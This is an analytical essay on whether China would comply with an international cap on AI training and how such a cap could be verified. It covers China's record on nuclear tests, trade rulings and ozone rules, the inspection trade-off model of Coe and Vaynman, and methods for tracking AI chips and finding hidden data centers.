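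How much China could have gained depends on how well it muffled the blast, a technique called decoupling. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang summarizes, found that decoupling had reduced a test's apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40 in rock. If the five tons were the apparent yield after full decoupling, the real yield would have been 100 to 200 tons in rock, or up to 350 tons in salt. China's past tests at the site were in granite and other rock. Tests above 100 tons can help improve a weapon's design, while smaller ones serve mainly for safety checks and simple low-yield devices. If the five tons were the real yield, China would have learned much less. Rodgers and Bermudez say the blast could also have been a safety experiment that went wrong, as several American ones did in the 1950s.

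The treaty's inspections could address such a dispute, but they can begin only after the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications. The two governments have turned to private talks about China's arsenal amid doubts over its compliance, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). In October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that the two had discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, an idea that China reportedly raised first. The proposal is evidence against the view that Beijing rejects all foreign access, though such visits would not reveal what happened in 2020.

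The charge is plausible but so far unproven. China has clearly stopped its large tests, but nobody outside the two governments can say whether it has stopped the smallest ones.

### The annual American compliance report

The State Department publishes a yearly report on other countries' compliance with arms agreements. The April 2025 edition says the United States "remains concerned" about Chinese and Russian adherence to their test moratoria, citing a lack of transparency. It does not list the 2020 event, and neither did any earlier edition, according to The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself*. The government may have lacked confidence in its evidence at first or may have kept it classified. Either way, for more than five years other countries could not use the published reports to examine the most serious charge against China.

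In its April 2025 report, the State Department said the Chinese military had continued biological research with possible military uses and had used AI in it (The Washington Times, 2025). An earlier edition cited work on marine toxins, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Biological Weapons Convention permits toxin research for protective purposes, so the accusation depends on intent, and the department does not allege an offensive program. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* (Federation of American Scientists, 2020) criticized the reports for offering little evidence for their findings. This makes them a poor basis for counting violations, though they are useful as a list of American suspicions.

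### Trade rules and rulings

Dodge and Hochberg base much of their case on China's conduct in trade, but their example is an article about the decline of Lucent, an American telephone equipment maker. The World Trade Organization (WTO) record covers far more than one company.

When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, it promised to cut tariffs, open service industries, report its subsidies and stop making foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access. It cut average tariffs from about 15 percent to under 10 percent by 2010, but did poorly on the promises that were harder to measure. For years it did not report subsidies by local governments, and foreign companies continued to complain that officials pressed them to share technology. In January 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Washington had "erred" in supporting China's entry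 on terms that had failed to open its economy. China says that it has met its accession commitments and that its critics want changes it never agreed to. Part of the dispute is about the terms themselves, because WTO rules barely address an economy in which the ruling party can steer private companies without a written order.

China has a better record when it loses a specific case. In 2012, the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China lost in 2014 and removed the export quotas and duties by May 2015. In 2018, James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu of the Cato Institute reviewed the complaints against China and found that it usually responded to losing by opening its market at least somewhat.

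Legal scholars call some of China's compliance with trade rulings "paper compliance", because China changes the rule without giving up the advantage. A WTO panel ruled in 2012 that China discriminated against foreign payment card companies. China agreed to comply by July 2013, but American Express did not get a license to process payments in Chinese currency until June 2020, when domestic companies already dominated the market. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a government can keep what it gained while a case was under way. In the rare earths dispute, more than three years passed between the complaint and the end of the restrictions. A delay of that length would be far too long for an AI agreement with a response window of a year.

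The United States also has an imperfect record on trade agreements, which complicates the comparison with China. It has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. When a panel ruled against American tariffs on Chinese goods in 2020, the United States appealed to the body it had disabled and left the tariffs in place.

### The Phase One shortfall

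The clearest numerical failure in China's record is on trade. In January 2020, China agreed to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calculated that China had committed to buy about $502 billion in total and bought about $289 billion, or 57 percent. It bought none of the additional $200 billion. Purchases of farm products reached 83 percent of the target, while energy reached 37 percent.

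Chinese officials blamed the shortfall on the pandemic, which did cut travel and disrupt shipping. Boeing, whose sales counted toward the goal, also could not deliver its grounded 737 MAX, and Bown considered the targets unrealistic from the start. But China fell far short even in farm goods, where demand was strong, and it did not openly seek to renegotiate the targets. It did carry out many of the deal's technical promises. By October 2020, the US government counted at least 50 of 57 technical commitments on agriculture as complete, such as approvals for American meat plants.

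Public customs statistics showed the shortfall every month, but the United States did little about it. It opened a formal investigation of China's compliance in October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover spying on governments or armies, and it was not a treaty. The United States had been preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking when the two governments made the pledge.

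Early evidence on China's compliance was mixed. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported within weeks that hackers it linked to China had tried to enter the networks of technology and pharmaceutical companies, starting the day after the announcement. In June 2016 FireEye, another security company, reported on 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese interests. It had seen about 60 network compromises a month by these groups in early 2013, and fewer than ten by May 2016.

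The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused all of it. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking that May, and Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and cracking down on officers who sold their services on the side. FireEye also thought the remaining attacks had become more focused. Some of the drop could therefore have come from hackers learning to avoid notice, since a security company can count only the intrusions it finds.

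The improvement didn't last. In December 2018, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers who, they said, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Their group had broken into companies that manage clients' computer systems, and through them into the clients' networks. The United States and Britain said China had broken its pledge. Beijing called the charges fabricated and said it opposes commercial hacking. The hacking resumed as relations worsened in a trade war, which suggests that China kept the pledge while it expected to be punished for breaking it and still valued the relationship.

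It is unclear whether the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 also breached the pledge. Dodge and Hochberg list technology, finance and chemical companies among the targets, along with government bodies, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. But the pledge forbids such theft only when the aim is to help companies compete, and outsiders can rarely prove why a spy agency took the files.

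### The banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, a binding environmental treaty, required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China received money from the treaty's fund for helping factories switch, then reported that it had stopped production.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the gas was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. They calculated that world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, after 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not explain a sudden increase, so somebody was probably making the gas again, most likely in eastern Asia.

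The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that 18 Chinese companies in ten provinces had acknowledged using CFC-11 in foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The New York Times visited Xingfu, a town in Shandong province with many refrigerator factories, where one owner said nobody had come to check what they used.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using air monitors on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the wind often arrives from China. They ran weather models backward from spikes in the readings and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. Most of this increase came from Shandong and neighboring Hebei. Eastern China's increase accounted for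 at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The source of the rest remained unknown because few stations monitor the air from other industrial regions.

China's government did not deny that illegal production existed. It inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018, found the gas at only a few, and questioned whether violations on that scale could explain the readings. But it also raided producers, prosecuted offenders and began to build its own monitoring network. Emissions then fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated that eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than the yearly average for 2014 to 2017 and below the level before the violation. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

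The foam still holds much of the illegal gas. Park and colleagues estimated the extra stock in eastern China at up to 112,000 tonnes, which will leak out over decades. But they thought the quick response had probably prevented any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

The violation lasted about five years before scientists published the first evidence, and about one more year after that. Foreign monitoring worked without China's permission, and the exposure brought results because Beijing had little reason to defend the factories. Neither condition would necessarily hold for AI, because a training run releases no gas that monitors in Korea could detect, and the government would protect a secret national project.

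### State policy and local evasion

The CFC-11 case looks like local evasion of a central rule. There is no evidence that Beijing ordered the production, which earned small factories a little money and embarrassed the country. Chinese local officials have long had reason to ignore violations, because their superiors reward them for growth and investment and they often have close ties to the companies they supervise. During the national campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors. The central government made progress after it sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials.

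The nuclear test, if it happened, would be at the other extreme, because only the state has nuclear weapons. State companies made the M-11 sales, which served China's alliance with Pakistan. Much of the later trade in missile parts went through private dealers, whom Beijing could probably have stopped with more effort. The United States offered a reward of up to $5 million for information on one Chinese businessman, Li Fangwei, whom it accused of supplying Iran's missile program for years. A government that repeatedly fails to act on such warnings shares responsibility for the sales, even if it didn't order them.

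An AI agreement would need to distinguish local cheating from cheating by the central government. If a Chinese company exceeded a training limit with help from a provincial government that regarded it as a local champion, Beijing might welcome the news and shut the project down, as it did with the foam factories. Inspectors could then work with the central government. If Beijing ran the project itself, complaining would only prompt it to hide the work better. Small factories can make foam in sheds, but a company would struggle to assemble the chips for a frontier model without the central government noticing, so purely local evasion is less likely at that scale.

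### How poor the record is

McGuire's judgment fits missile exports in the 1990s and the commercial hacking after 2016. Scholars who have studied more of the record find it mixed. Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) traces how China moved from rejecting nonproliferation rules to adopting many of them, largely under American pressure and inducements, with more progress on nuclear exports than on missiles. Ann Kent's *Beyond Compliance* (2007) examines Chinese conduct in several international organizations and finds that compliance had generally improved but varied by field. Both books predate Xi's rule, so they do not show whether the trend continued.

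China has mostly kept commitments that are specific and easy to check, such as cutting tariffs, ending large nuclear tests and removing measures that lost at the WTO. It has done worse with promises that are open to interpretation or whose breach is hard to prove, including those on subsidies, missile parts and hacking. Phase One is an exception, because China missed its targets even though they were exact and the shortfall was public. It faced almost no penalty for doing so. Kimball (2026) observes in *The CTBT at 30* that no state is openly violating the test ban. This doesn't rule out secret violations, but it shows that even an unratified treaty can make an open breach unattractive.

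This pattern gives limited support to the premise that Beijing intends to cheat. It shows a government that keeps its promises more reliably when others can see a breach and will respond, not one that signs agreements in order to break them, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. But none of these commitments required China to give up a capability it considered vital, so its conduct under a cap on AI training could be worse than its average. McGuire expects China to reject such a cap today and to break it if it signed, but argues that China would be far more likely to comply if the American lead were wide enough for Beijing to fear detection and reprisal. On this argument, China's compliance depends on circumstances that other governments can change.

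## What open and closed societies can see of each other

Whether Beijing would fear detection depends partly on how much foreigners can see inside China. Critics of arms control have long argued that secrecy favors closed states. A foreign analyst can follow an American weapons program through newspapers, congressional budgets, court files and company accounts, while an autocracy publishes little such information and can punish people who talk. Even if both governments were equally willing to cheat, the closed one could expect to get away with it more often.

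### From the Baruch Plan to spy satellites

In June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body control atomic energy. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no country could veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning atomic weapons instead, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Only the United States had the bomb then, so under Gromyko's plan it would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

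The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, a top-secret estimate from 1951, judged that Moscow had "far more information on the US" than Washington had on the Soviet Union. The United States could therefore learn more than the Soviet Union at first from a mutual count of forces. Later stages would be riskier, because inspectors might reach American research, factories and new weapons. The analysts were convinced that Moscow would join any such scheme in bad faith, and they doubted that the early advantage would be easy to secure.

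In *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference*, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, an offer that became known as Open Skies. That evening, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Eisenhower that the flights would only help both intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. Bohlen (1955) described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. If the CIA was right about who knew more, the United States had more to learn from the photographs, which gave Khrushchev a practical reason to refuse.

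The United States then took the photographs without permission. From July 1956, the CIA flew high-altitude U-2 planes over the Soviet Union. Soviet radar detected them, but Moscow stayed silent because a complaint would have drawn attention to its inability to shoot them down. In May 1960, a Soviet missile hit one. The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* recounts that American officials described the aircraft as a weather plane until Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive.

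Satellites soon replaced the planes. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* lowered the American intelligence estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers from between 50 and 100 to between 10 and 25. Censors have removed the passages that identify the new evidence, but American spy satellites had begun returning film the year before. The agencies still had good coverage of only a little over half of the most likely missile areas, and Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 launchers. Secrecy hurt Moscow too, because Soviet propaganda had encouraged the earlier overestimate, which helped justify a large American buildup.

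Satellites also made new agreements possible. A proposed freeze on missiles had failed in 1964, when verifying it would have required inspectors. In 1972, the superpowers limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means" of verification, such as satellites, or deliberately hiding things from them. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so much ordinary secrecy remained legal. Satellites also revealed little about work inside ordinary-looking buildings, such as the germ weapons research behind Biopreparat's civilian cover.

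### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that what inspectors would see besides evidence of compliance is a greater obstacle to arms agreements than fear of cheating. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

In their basic model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. Under a closed deal, the watching state relies on its own satellites and spies. Under an open deal, the other state also cooperates, for example by admitting inspectors. In each period, a secret program succeeds with probability *λ*, and the watching state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. Let *S* be the total value that the agreement creates for both states compared with its collapse, *G* the cheater's gain from success compared with punishment,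 and *k* the cost of an attempt. Leaving out the discount on future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the expected gain from cheating. The left side is the most a cheater can expect to lose, since the other state withdraws the agreement's benefits if it detects the program or if the program succeeds and so becomes known. Solving for *τ* gives the minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

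The security requirement sets a maximum on access. Inspectors may learn where to aim missiles, which defenses are weak or whom to recruit for a coup. If that knowledge is valuable enough, the inspecting state will prefer to attack or build up its own forces, and the other state, expecting this, will refuse inspections. An open deal is possible only if some level of access satisfies both requirements.

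Without the security problem, the model always allows a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than if it had armed without an agreement, and the other state would respond at least as quickly. This is a useful reply to people who think a fast breakout rules out any agreement, but it assumes that complying doesn't set a state back. A country that had halted AI training and needed months to restart would be worse off than one that had never stopped.

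### A worked example

Suppose a secret program has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each month. The agreement is worth 20 to the two countries together, success is worth 50 to the cheater, and an attempt costs 1 a month. The expected gain from cheating is 10 percent of 50, minus 1, or 4. To offset that gain, there must be at least a 20 percent chance that cheating ends the agreement and its value of 20 is lost. Success would end the agreement 10 percent of the time, so inspectors must detect the program in at least 11 percent of the months when it does not succeed (0.10/0.90).

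Suppose also that the inspecting country would break the agreement to exploit any advantage worth more than 10. The table gives invented figures for two countries, one with civilian laboratories and the other with laboratories on military bases.

| Access | Monthly chance of detection | Inspectors' advantage, civilian laboratories | Inspectors' advantage, military laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
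| Satellites only | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Declared sites | 8% | 2 | 6 |
| Declared sites and some others on request | 15% | 5 | 14 |
| Any place at any time | 40% | 12 | 25 |

The country with civilian laboratories can accept visits on request, which detect enough without revealing too much. The country with military laboratories has no acceptable option, even if it intends to comply. If better instruments raised detection at declared sites from 8 to 12 percent without revealing anything more, that country could accept visits to those sites.

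### Iraq, Britain and the INF inspectors

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. They wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had concealed weapons work but also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Because a government may also refuse inspectors to protect its leader, refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, though Iraq did plan to resume its programs once sanctions ended. Better inspections might not have satisfied the US government, which wanted Saddam gone anyway.

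Democracies have refused inspections for similar reasons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would expose what its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". British leaders feared that France would stop believing their promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defenses in the Philippines. Limits on large warships avoided the problem because spies and newspapers could follow the ships' construction.

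In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later concluded that it could not accept them itself. The INF Treaty instead provided for continuous monitoring at one factory on each side. A scanner at the Soviet factory could distinguish a banned missile from a similar permitted one without revealing the permitted missile's design. Soviet political leaders had decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of a later book by Vaynman, says that uncertainty from political changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits that account.

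These cases show that the trade-off can prevent or shape an agreement, but not how often it does. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but it doesn't measure how much inspections could have reduced that spending.

### What the United States and China can learn about each other's AI

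Although China is the more closed society, some of its AI companies are in some ways more open than their American rivals. American companies sell access to their best models but mostly keep the weights and training methods secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training method. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, have published the weights of strong models, so American researchers can download and examine them. DeepSeek also reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

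| Subject | What China can learn about the United States | What the United States can learn about China |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Behavior through paid access, but usually not the weights | Behavior and weights of many published models |
| Training methods | Safety reports and some research papers | Often detailed technical papers |
| Chips and data centers | Company accounts, building permits, court files and satellite images | Some company accounts, public tenders, trade data and satellite images |
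| Secret government work | Leaks, congressional inquiries and espionage | Mainly espionage and defectors |

Published weights are poor evidence of compliance. They show what a released model can do, but not what the company has kept back or how many chips it owns. A company's account of its training run may be incomplete, and a secret state project would publish nothing. Chinese companies also publish by choice, and they or Beijing could stop it. An independent count of China's chips is therefore more useful for detecting a covert violation than China's openness about its models.

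China can supplement public information about American companies by spying on them. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a security consultancy that advises the US government. Gladstone's researchers learned of one theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's data center, though the article does not identify the thief. They also concluded that AI laboratories could not protect model weights from a determined state. OpenAI replied that the claims about its security appeared outdated.

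In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, 2026). *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (The New Indian Express, 2026) named six companies that had allegedly used millions of exchanges with American models. Two months later, American intelligence warned that China was mobilizing officials, companies and private citizens to steal AI and chip technology (The Korea Daily, *China AI Espionage*, 2026). These accusations come from one side, and the United States spies on China too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had broken into the networks of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.

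Distillation reveals little about whether an American company is complying with a limit on training. China could know a lot about American technology and still be unsure whether the US is complying.

### Large secrets in democracies

The United States has kept very large projects secret from its own public. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know its purpose. Harry Truman learned the details only after becoming president. The project was much less secret from Moscow, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on information about the bomb. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin. If AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that could be a similar clue today.

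Wartime censorship helped protect the Manhattan Project, but the United States has kept large secrets in peacetime too. In 1958, the Air Force canceled a spy satellite system that was already public knowledge, according to *The Cold War Setting*. A secret program, Corona, continued disguised as scientific flights, and the government did not declassify it until 1995. An AI project would be harder to hide in some ways, since engineers change employers and large data centers need local permits. But the government could classify the work inside a publicly known data center, so China could not rely on American newspapers to reveal it.

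### Who would learn more from inspections

The CIA's reasoning from 1951 also applies to counting chips. Suppose the United States and China each have 100 large data centers, and that China has identified 90 of the American ones while the United States has identified 60 of the Chinese ones. If both countries declared all their sites and let inspectors check them, China would learn of 10 more sites and the United States would learn of 40 more. Inspections would reduce the advantage that secrecy gives China, so China might refuse them. Unequal openness could therefore prevent an agreement as well as help one side cheat on it.

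The United States leads in AI, so it would have more valuable methods to lose if inspectors had access to laboratories. Gan describes a verified pause in which inspectors count chips, confine training to audited data centers and make research transparent. Transparent research would help a follower copy the leader and catch up sooner. Inspectors visiting data centers might also learn where an attack would work. Gladstone's researchers described one costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

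*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) emphasizes two features of technology that affect arms control, which are how easily outsiders can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. The harder the uses are to distinguish, the more closely inspectors must look, and the more embedded the technology is, the more unrelated secrets they may see. Limits on how people use AI face both problems, while inspectors can count chips without seeing many unrelated secrets. Checking what the chips are computing would require more access, unless engineers can build a device that, like the INF scanner, reveals only whether a training run is allowed.

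## Whether a secret AI project could be found

A device that checked training runs would work only on chips that inspectors knew about. A government could obey the rules in every declared data center and train a forbidden model somewhere else, much as Iraq worked on a bomb outside its declared nuclear sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, therefore divide verification into three tasks: ensuring that monitored chips are used within the rules, tracking new chips until they reach a monitored site, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. Finding hidden chips is the weak point, and it gets harder as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

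### From the chip factory to the data center

Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation. Very few companies can do this work. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could record each chip as it left the factory, and others at the data center could confirm that it arrived. The agreement would normally forbid sending a chip anywhere else.

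If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop production. This rule would matter most in China, where Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them. Beijing would have to admit inspectors to SMIC's plants or close some of them. A secret factory is unlikely for now, because making frontier chips takes large, complex plants. If simpler chips became good enough, secret factories would be more practical, but they would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centers they supplied.

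The basic check is to compare the chips a company received with those it can show, as the IAEA does with uranium. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, describes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, but Nvidia's own count found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The count revealed a gap of about 50,000 but not where those chips were, and some, all or none of them may have gone to China.

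A chip could also report its own location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) described a tool for this that Nvidia had announced without a start date. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not to identify the building it is in.

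### Checking what monitored chips do

In a declared data center, sensors outside the chips can measure power use and network traffic. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results continually, while a finished model can answer questions using far fewer. Restricting the connections between groups of chips would therefore hinder training more than ordinary use. Engineers could also build controls into the chips, such as a license that expires unless inspectors renew it. Cameras would help show whether anyone had tampered with the equipment.

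Inspectors could also rerun some of the work. The data center would record the code, inputs and results of each job, and inspectors would repeat a random sample on machines they trusted. If a company falsified 1 percent of its records, a sample of 300 jobs would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one false record, so inspectors would need to repeat only a small share of the work. But chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, and software that makes them do so can slow them down. The inspectors' machines would also handle the company's code and its customers' data, which could leak.

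If doubts remained, the operator could cut the power while inspectors made sure it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about monitored sites largely because this last resort needs no new technology. But they assume that each government enforces the rules at home, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty the asymmetric compliance objection raises.

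Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the two countries, each would send auditors to the other's chip factories and data centers. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the agreement is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can.

### Finding hidden chips

Countries would bring most existing chips into the system by declaring them, and investigators would search for the rest. Epoch AI has already used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

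Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centers holding about 3 million of the chips, or only 15 percent. It looked only for large sites and used public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images, so governments with customs records and spies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave around a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million chips is nearly 500 times as many as DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model.

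Satellites find data centers mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off nearly all of it as heat. It can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and cooling towers are unusual on buildings that small. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole facility fits inside a shipping container.

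In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10-megawatt limit on this single small test, and they note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whether 10 megawatts is good enough depends on how large a training run the agreement forbids. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The table gives estimates of how long a hidden site would need to reach a limit, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's usual maximum in training.

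| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could break a limit of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. A cheater would need a site nearly ten times as large to break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year. A lower limit leaves a greater margin of safety but is harder to verify.

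The number of places to search also rises quickly as the sites get smaller. One estimate is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, though it probably misses some in China. Inspectors could check that many. But between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers use more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a government disguised the purpose of its sites, even those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Informants would then matter more than satellites. A bigger project needs more staff and suppliers, any of whom might talk, but the Soviet germ weapons program employed tens of thousands of people for years before a senior insider defected.

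### What chip smuggling shows

China's purchases of banned chips give some evidence of how many chips can move without permission. Epoch AI estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered cases. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of that total: Megaspeed, and an alleged scheme by employees of the server maker Supermicro. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by each dealer's probable sales. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Their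 rough agreement is encouraging, but some reports contributed to both estimates.

Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling goes undetected. If 200,000 of the reported H100-equivalents really reached China and investigators had detected 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be 250,000. If they had detected only 10 percent, it would be 2 million. Epoch AI considers this whole range plausible and uses a median detection rate of 25 percent, based partly on how often investigators uncover tax evasion and corporate fraud.

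Other evidence also indicates that the trade is large. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China in 2024. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) found that restricted chips were still arriving through university purchases and Southeast Asian trade routes. Finished models can also provide clues to the hardware behind them, though a secret project that released nothing would leave no such clues. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found signs of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models.

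Smuggling on this scale is evidence that chip tracking would not be easy. But the smugglers had advantages that an agreement could remove. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, and the United States has no right to count chips in Chinese data centers. Under an agreement, China would have to declare smuggled chips along with the others, and many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centers. The greater danger is that China might buy chips through smugglers before signing and leave them out of its declaration, since neither the chipmakers nor the United States would have a record of where they went.

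### How much a secret project could do

Plan A appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that recommends a policy and predicts its effects. To work out whether cheating would succeed, the project estimated how much compute China could hide. It assumed that China would begin competently diverting chips a year before the deal, while the United States enforced its own policies well. Under those assumptions, it estimated with 80 percent confidence that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Alexander rounds the hidden share to 1.5 percent and says that investigators could trace the other 98.5 percent through customer records and the size of most data centers.

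The 98.5 percent figure is much higher than the 78 percent whose owners Epoch AI has identified or the 15 percent it has located. It is a forecast about a search that nobody has tried, and the AI Futures Project assumes that governments and chip companies would cooperate. Epoch AI worked from outside, so the figures don't directly contradict each other.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so between 200,000 and 2.8 million would be hidden. The secret project has about 500,000. A single site with that many H100s would draw roughly 500 megawatts, and satellites become unreliable only for sites that draw far less. Newer chips would use less power, and smaller sites would be harder to see, but splitting the project across several sites would involve more buildings and people.

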